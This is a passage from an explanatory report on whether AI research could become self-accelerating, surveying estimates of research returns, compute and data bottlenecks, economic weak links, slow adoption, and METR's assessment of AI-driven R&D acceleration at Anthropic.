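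Chip technology has had higher returns to research than software. Forethought cites Davidson's earlier estimate that the cost of computation has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI, though both figures may be somewhat too high. An *r* of 5 is far above the threshold, but a round of chip research takes much longer than a round of software research. Ord estimates that a round takes seconds for redesigning the software through which a model uses tools, months for improving pre-training, and decades for replacing the lithography process that prints the most advanced chips. A loop can therefore accelerate strongly from one round to the next and still contribute little within a year.

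In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a chip technology loop, in which AI improves the chips it runs on. If computing speeds double every two years and AI does all the work of improving them, then once chips are twice as fast, the AI works twice as fast. Each doubling would take half as long as the last, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit within four years. Ord objects that each doubling has required more labour and capital than the last, and that new generations of chips can't enter production arbitrarily quickly.

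Chip production works differently because it doesn't depend on new ideas. If a set of factories and robots can build a second set in two years, two sets can build two more in the next two years. Production grows exponentially at a constant rate, and that rate rises only if better technology shortens the time a set needs to copy itself.

The loops also reinforce each other. If *r* for software is below 1 but the hardware available for AI research grows steadily, software progress continues. In the growth equation, its rate settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times the growth rate of the hardware. With *r* at 0.7 and hardware doubling once a year, software would double about 2.3 times a year as long as the hardware kept growing at that rate. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) argues that the chip loops could still lead to an explosion if software alone stalls, although it might begin more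 gradually.

### Estimating *r* from human research

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, but *r* can be estimated from the record of what people have achieved. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty. In the growth equation, this means that

*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

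If efficiency doubles every six months while effort doubles every twelve, *r* is 2.

Forethought draws on several such estimates. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and found a central value of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas of software, its central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how much an AI learns from each unit of game experience, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

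Forethought's own estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. The median type of algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of around 4. The estimate counts every programmer as someone who improves algorithms, and Forethought advises treating it with particular caution.

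Forethought then adjusts the figures by judgement. Improvements made after the main training run might double *r*, and new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture might double it again, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a software explosion, because AI researchers on fixed hardware would lack the growing supply of compute that past researchers had. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the measurements, and the final range includes both progress that soon fades and progress that accelerates strongly.

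Tadepalli compares his estimate with other published ones, including those in a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, and a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues, *Estimating Idea Production*.

| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, with growing hardware | none given | 1 to 4 | several fields, adjusted by judgement |
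| Forethought, with fixed hardware | none given | 0.5 to 2 | the same, lowered by judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | image recognition |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | image recognition |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 | language models and image recognition |

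Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The estimates also share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be.

### What counts as efficiency and effort

Much of the disagreement comes from different measures of efficiency. The next table shows how much they matter by dividing six efficiency rates by the same growth in research effort. For that growth, it uses Tadepalli's estimate that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Tadepalli combines the first four efficiency rates in his own work. The fifth is Forethought's, and the last is Ho's best guess for all stages of training.

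| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Pre-training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Running language models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Training and running language models (Forethought) | 4 times | 1.6 |
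| All stages of training (Ho) | 10 times | 2.7 |

The low figure in the first row comes from the research that found the Transformer's advantage growing with the size of the training run. According to that research, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, with a factor of 2,700 coming from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. If a fixed stock of hardware ruled out further scale-dependent gains, software progress would come nowhere near sustaining itself. But that is probably too pessimistic, because AI researchers could still look for methods that work especially well at the large scale developers have already reached.

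Running a model more efficiently directly increases the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, whereas training it more efficiently does not. Tadepalli therefore treats the fourth row as the best measure, although it comes from the prices of a few open models over about a year and a half. More efficient training can also help if the developer uses the savings to build a more capable model, but the simple equation leaves out this effect.

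The measure of effort is uncertain as well. Tadepalli considers annual staff growth of about 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold plausible. With his central rate of efficiency progress, *r* falls from 1.4 to 0.8 across that range. Headcounts also include people who do little research, so the true *r* is higher if the number of productive researchers has grown more slowly than total staff. It is lower if growing compute produced some of the progress that the calculation credits to researchers. The periods don't match either, since the table divides some efficiency gains that began in 2012 by staff growth that began a decade later.

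### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replaces the single condition on *r* with two. He defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Each has its own returns to research, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

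If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. Research output can then never exceed the human workforce's output multiplied by

1/(1 − *x*)^2.6,

where *x* is the share of tasks that AI can do. This has the same form as the upper limit in Davidson's compute model, with a slightly smaller exponent. At 90% automation, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about 370-fold, and the ceiling would stay there until AI learned to do more tasks.

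If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same compute has to cover more tasks. A developer whose chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers still has only that much AI labour, however versatile it becomes. Research output can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, and ideas keep getting harder to find. Efficiency therefore plays the same role in the model as population growth does in theories of long-run economic growth.

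The efficiency condition is the *r* of the simple equation, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07. To estimate capability returns, he uses the 96 tasks on which METR measures time horizons. From the tasks' lengths, he infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software, so with fixed hardware the horizon would double about every 285 days. From these figures he gets capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

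Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions hold in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share.

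The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with rates in the slowest fifth of the draws and in 85% of those with rates in the fastest fifth. This agrees with the table of efficiency measures, where changing that one rate moves *r* from 0.1 to 2.7.

The capability estimate appears to meet its condition easily, but it depends on stronger assumptions. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, which was not true of GPT-5. He also relies on METR's automatically scored tasks. If models improve more slowly at choosing what to investigate than at those tasks, the share of work that only humans can do could shrink too slowly for the capability condition to hold.

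Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, which the simple equation assumes from the start. If AI did take over every research task, the human bottleneck would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. He also acknowledges that the model leaves out compute for experiments and counts better-than-human skill at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain. Other forecasts treat that skill as a main driver of an explosion.

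### Estimates that put the loop well below the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues find that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for an explosion. According to Tadepalli, they also distinguish between capability and efficiency but focus on measuring the overall response of one quantity to another. Tadepalli derives these responses from a model of individual tasks, which takes more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

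Naam is more pessimistic. He wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously eventually, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway process unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

If Naam's figure were a value of *r*, it would be between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than any of the published ranges above. With an *r* of 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the last, so if the first took 30 days, the second would take 16 months. Only the narrowest measure of efficiency, which leaves out all gains that depend on scale, gives a value that low. The figure is easier to reconcile with the others if it describes the present loop, in which people still do much of the work. Some of Naam's evidence concerns how much research AI does now, including OpenAI's records of how often its models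 finish research tasks without help. The loop can be weak today because AI does only part of the work, even if *r* would be above 1 once AI did all of it.

Better data would narrow these estimates but wouldn't settle the question. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the returns change later. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would show acceleration, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the curve would never reach infinity. A fall of just over 6% in the returns to efficiency research would be enough to take Tadepalli's central estimate below 1.

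## What could keep progress slow

Most estimates of *r* treat research as if labour were its only input. Research also needs chips, data, time and judgement. If a developer can't quickly get more of one of these, the shortage limits what it gains from more of the others.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of them instantaneous. The other 10 hours are unchanged, so the project is only 10 times faster, however good the AI is. An AI that did its part 100 times faster would already come close to this limit, since the project would take 10.9 hours and be about 9 times faster than before.

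But the limit stays at 10 only while people still have to do a tenth of the work. In Tadepalli's model, that share shrinks as AI becomes more capable, falling by about 60% with each doubling of METR's time horizon. A share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, which would raise the limit from 10 to 25 and then to about 60.

People can also reorganise the work. If AI can simulate thousands of designs in advance, a team may need one physical test instead of five. Tadepalli's ceiling at 90% automation is about 370-fold rather than 10-fold because he assumes that plentiful AI work can partly substitute for scarce human work. How far one input can substitute for another matters for most of the proposed bottlenecks, and researchers have argued about it most for compute.

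### Compute for experiments

AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might soon get as much as possible out of every experiment. Each further improvement would then take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If a lab responds by using twice as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If it uses four times as much, the elasticity is 2. If it changes nothing, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the elasticity is 0. When the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips can speed up progress, but this limit disappears when the elasticity is 1 or higher.

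In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson works out these limits with a standard formula:

pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *K* is compute, *L* is research labour and σ is the elasticity. Both inputs equal 1 today. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour increases and compute stays at 1.

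| Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the elasticity in AI research were similar, it argued, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

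In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, to compare each company's compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, compute bottlenecks would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

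They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models, and the estimate became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results conflict because they use different prices. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The first result uses the price of compute, which fell relative to wages, so the companies seemed to be switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the leading models grew so quickly. By that measure, the companies were spending more of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, as they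 would if researchers couldn't do without it.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments, which the second analysis is about, is therefore constant by assumption. The higher estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different calculation lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. In Davidson's formula, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow progress to become about 300 times faster.

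Forethought replies that when better algorithms make software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. However, training runs grew faster than the total stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.8, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time.

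The manufacturing figure is a poor guide for other reasons. Such studies usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And an elasticity of 0.71 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only six times faster. Davidson finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because these researchers could learn from smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. He bases this on his own judgement after talking to AI researchers, not on measurements.

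The limit also depends on the formula's equal weights. If laboratories currently lack good researchers more than they lack chips, compute should have a smaller weight. At an elasticity of 0.71, lowering that weight from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the limit from 6 to 56.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would matter more later in an explosion than at the start. With a thousand times the labour, the table gives a speed of 10 for an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 for an elasticity of 1, but with a million times the labour, the speeds are 24 and 1,000. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. An exchange in Epoch AI's newsletter arrives at a similar view, that it is more useful to ask how much compute limits would lower the probability of an explosion than whether they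 exist.

### The time it takes to train a model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for training and compute for experiments as separate bottlenecks. Each training run also adds to the time a round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the "generation time".

Suppose a full training run takes three months and occupies all the chips set aside for training, while software efficiency doubles every month. The developer can finish only four models a year, each with about eight times the effective compute of the last. The AI doing the research will always have been trained with methods that are three to six months old. Long training runs therefore slow the feedback loop, and they also make progress less smooth because each step is larger. Developers can reduce both effects by improving a finished model with further training and better tools between full runs.

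They can also use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. But a shorter run on the same chips uses less compute, and some of the best methods, including the Transformer, work much better in larger runs. Forethought concedes in an essay on data that this could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. If holding training compute constant halved the rate of algorithmic progress, it would also halve *r*. Davidson and Houlden's central value would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold. Tadepalli's simulations don't capture this risk because his model also leaves out limits on training compute.

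### Data and research judgement

Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. Forethought points out that faster progress may not require even more text, because better software includes methods for learning the same things from less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought expects the quality of the data and the subjects it covers to be bigger problems than the amount.

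Developers currently improve AI by paying experts to demonstrate difficult work and by building practice tasks from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the best experts, people can't supply better examples, so the AI has to produce them itself, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer. This is easiest where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in mathematics and programming.

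A lack of training data could slow progress when AI invents something new. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI replaced it with a better design, no such material would exist at first, and the AI might be worse at working with the new design than with the old one. It could write thousands of examples for its successor to learn from, but that would take time and compute.

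Forethought argues that both problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If two steps would have taken 4 months and 1 month, making each 50% longer gives 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still much shorter. This holds only if the slowdown factor, 1.5 in this example, stays about the same from step to step. If each step would have been 5% shorter than the last, a slowdown factor that grew by 6% per step would cancel the acceleration. Several estimates of *r* are close enough to 1 for this to matter.

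Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, because a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but few records show how a good researcher chooses a problem or decides to abandon an experiment.

Critics expect longer delays. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed says that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed thinks developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such frictions to stretch takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose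 company builds practice environments for AI developers, describes a more immediate shortage. Environments that train models to resist attacks require experts in such attacks, and few are available to hire. Developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Davidson expects the market to overcome these shortages, but although money can attract more experts, it can't shorten a year-long study to a week.

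Better research taste can make up for a shortage of experiments only up to a point. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and 5 lead to an improvement, choosing better experiments might raise that to 20 without any new chips. Even perfect choices would give only 100, a twentyfold gain, unless each experiment also needed less compute or the improvements became larger.

AI may also have to keep relearning this judgement as the field changes. A reader of Forethought's essay suggests that an explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI can learn from about as few examples as people do, because experience with old methods would soon go out of date. Forethought expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of research with the least data, while AI does the rest much faster. That would allow a large early speedup, but people would still limit the pace until AI could learn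 those parts too.

### Chips and power

Progress before full automation depends heavily on new hardware, and therefore on growing budgets. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps rising at its recent rate, it will go from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

Spending also runs into physical limits, because chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. AI could improve their designs, but at first it could do little to speed up construction. A shortage of chips or power would therefore delay full automation and leave fewer chips for experiments afterwards.

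A developer could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. If research uses a tenth of its chips, moving the rest would quickly give research ten times as many. The developer would lose the revenue that pays for new chips, so it might do this only if it expected a very large gain within months.

### Weak links in the economy

Even if AI capability rises quickly, economic output may not. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks "weak links" when they hold back everything that depends on them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million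 times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here *s* is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and automating it would raise output by only 18%. The same automation would raise output by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and would more than triple it with 0.75.

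These one-time gains assume that the economy otherwise stays the same, with office workers who lose their jobs not moving into other work and AI not inventing anything. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving as they have across American private business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

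The simulations rely on uncertain estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how quickly machines had taken over tasks, a step they call "heroic". They found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in private business, but if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also warn that the numbers in their draft may change. Some already differ from an earlier version, cited by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

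In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, bringing growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that when tasks hold each other back, automating the last ones adds the most to output. In the 100-hour project, going from 90% to 91% automation raises the limit on the speedup from 10 to 11 times, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100 times. Steady automation can therefore make growth accelerate near the end.

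Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. Their formula implies that if people always had to do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output less than fourfold, and growth would eventually fall to the slow rate at which people improve. They suggest that running a kindergarten classroom and caring for a confused patient at night may need people for decades. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon AI and robots can do such work, and whether anyone will want them to. How soon depends partly on robotics, so even fast progress in software could leave these weak links in place for years.

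### Slow adoption

In their April 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. In a September guide to the essay, they stress that they expect these effects to be gradual even if AI capabilities advance rapidly.

They divide the spread of a technology into four stages. In slides on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models, a code editor built on them, individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and finally software tailored to each person. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people still have to learn what it is good for, and their employers may have to reorganise the work or wait for new laws. Air traffic control still uses technology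 from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. *GATE* acknowledges that its model leaves out rules that could reserve work for human lawyers or judges.

Narayanan and Kapoor also note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use of reasoning models rose sharply. So although some barriers to adoption are habits that change slowly, developers can remove others by redesigning the product.

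Narayanan and Kapoor think the same outside limits would keep self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent, because a better technical design can't remove those limits. This argument is more persuasive for hospitals and courts than for an AI laboratory that uses its own systems. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

Slow adoption could still hold back capability if AI has to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether AGI can be developed in isolation from the real world. Forethought replies that a learning method often transfers even when a trained model doesn't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, for example, though a model trained on one game can't play the other. 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience, which would be more than enough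 if AI could learn a job from as little as a person needs.

Firms might refuse to share such recordings because their know-how sets them apart from competitors. Forethought gives the example of three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise to $9. If only two sold, profits would be $5, but the one that held out could demand $4 of that. Each company would therefore have a reason to hold out rather than accept an equal $3 share of the $9. Forethought still expects exclusive deals and competition to overcome most of this resistance, and expects AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

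Weak links and slow adoption can together keep a very fast takeoff from showing up in growth figures. Suppose AI goes from matching experts to far surpassing them at all cognitive work within a year, but the economy takes ten years to absorb it. If the total gain in output is 18%, it adds about 1.7 percentage points a year, raising growth from 2% to just under 4%. A 50% gain raises growth to about 6%. Output doesn't come close to doubling within four years in either case.

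Jones warns that weak links don't slow the risks in the same way. Producing something requires every link to work, but causing damage may require breaking only one. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system, even if that AI can't do most other jobs and adds little to GDP.

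## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it, so the feedback loop may already have started. Its strength is hard to measure, partly because "speedup" can mean several things. Uplift is how much more people achieve today than the same people would without AI. Acceleration, in the company records discussed here, is how much faster progress is today than in an earlier period. A company can accelerate without uplift by buying more chips or hiring better researchers. It can also have a large uplift and no acceleration if the help from AI only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

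Growth across the whole industry can also speed up without any one company growing faster. Todd shows that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic came to make up more of the total, the total's growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had. The best evidence on research therefore comes from records of a single company.

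### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic adds that the increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the week's work takes 56% as long, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Researchers could gain more by moving to projects that need a lot of code, but some of the extra code may be worth little. In a July note on Anthropic's figures, METR (2026) suggests that some researchers may be producing code with no research value because they enjoy working that way.

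Research also needs compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a simple formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With compute fixed, doubling the rate of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. The July note gives the same figure as a guess for when overall research uplift would reach 2.

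Progress comes from increasingly large training runs as well as from software. The table assumes that software and training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. All figures are multiples of the earlier level.

| Effective research labour | Rate of software progress | Rate of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
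| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, a company's models can improve twice as fast only if AI makes its researchers more than seven times as productive, unless some other input has also grown faster than before. The exponents are uncertain, but the calculation shows why many researchers thought AI assistance alone was unlikely to double the pace of progress.

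The table can also help check claims about productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a report that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the report means that the company would do as well without AI if its technical employees did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely. The model's system card, which Anthropic published with it, put the overall research uplift "well short of" 2. In Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain in labour would raise that uplift to slightly above 2, so the fourfold figure probably covered only part of the work.

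People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey in which 349 technical workers reported a median 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work, but says there are reasons to doubt gains of that size. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

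### What METR found at Anthropic

METR later got much closer access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and on 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

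The evaluators saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

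METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some disagreement remains within the team.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than the scores suggest, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models,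 which would make the comparison misleading.

METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If the earlier rate was actually 25% higher than measured, for example, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

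Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that completed training between July and October 2026. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could instead fit a single step up from Mythos, with the rate of progress unchanged. Adding the internal models makes that account much harder to defend, and helps explain how Anthropic could be accelerating while the public index stayed close to its existing trend.

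### How much the redactions matter

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Before the redactions, METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say that it had relied on hidden evidence, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions.

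Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of the conclusions and promised an analysis from Anthropic.

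The unpublished evidence might not settle the matter even if Anthropic released it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors as well as regulators had an interest in its rate of progress. METR's independence makes its assessment more credible than a company announcement, but the public evidence consists mainly of one index and METR's judgement.

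### What an 80% share means

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research done or the progress made. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase of 1. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

| Overall pace (earlier rate = 1) | AI's share of the increase | Pace without the added AI help | Speedup from the added AI help |
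|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 times |

Researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, so the total speedup compared with having no AI would be somewhat larger. For example, if AI had already made progress 1.1 times as fast by then, the second row's speedup would rise from about 1.7 to 1.8.

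The share also applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. AI's average share over the preceding year would therefore be lower.

METR confidently rules out only one rival cause, faster growth in training compute. Larger training runs still contribute to Anthropic's progress, but if compute grows at the same rate in both periods, it can't explain why progress sped up. Ruling it out also weakens the idea that Mythos Preview owed its lead to an unusually large training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that in that case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend, but the later internal models appear to have kept up the faster pace. The post also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its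 internal benchmarks, which is harder to rule out from public evidence.

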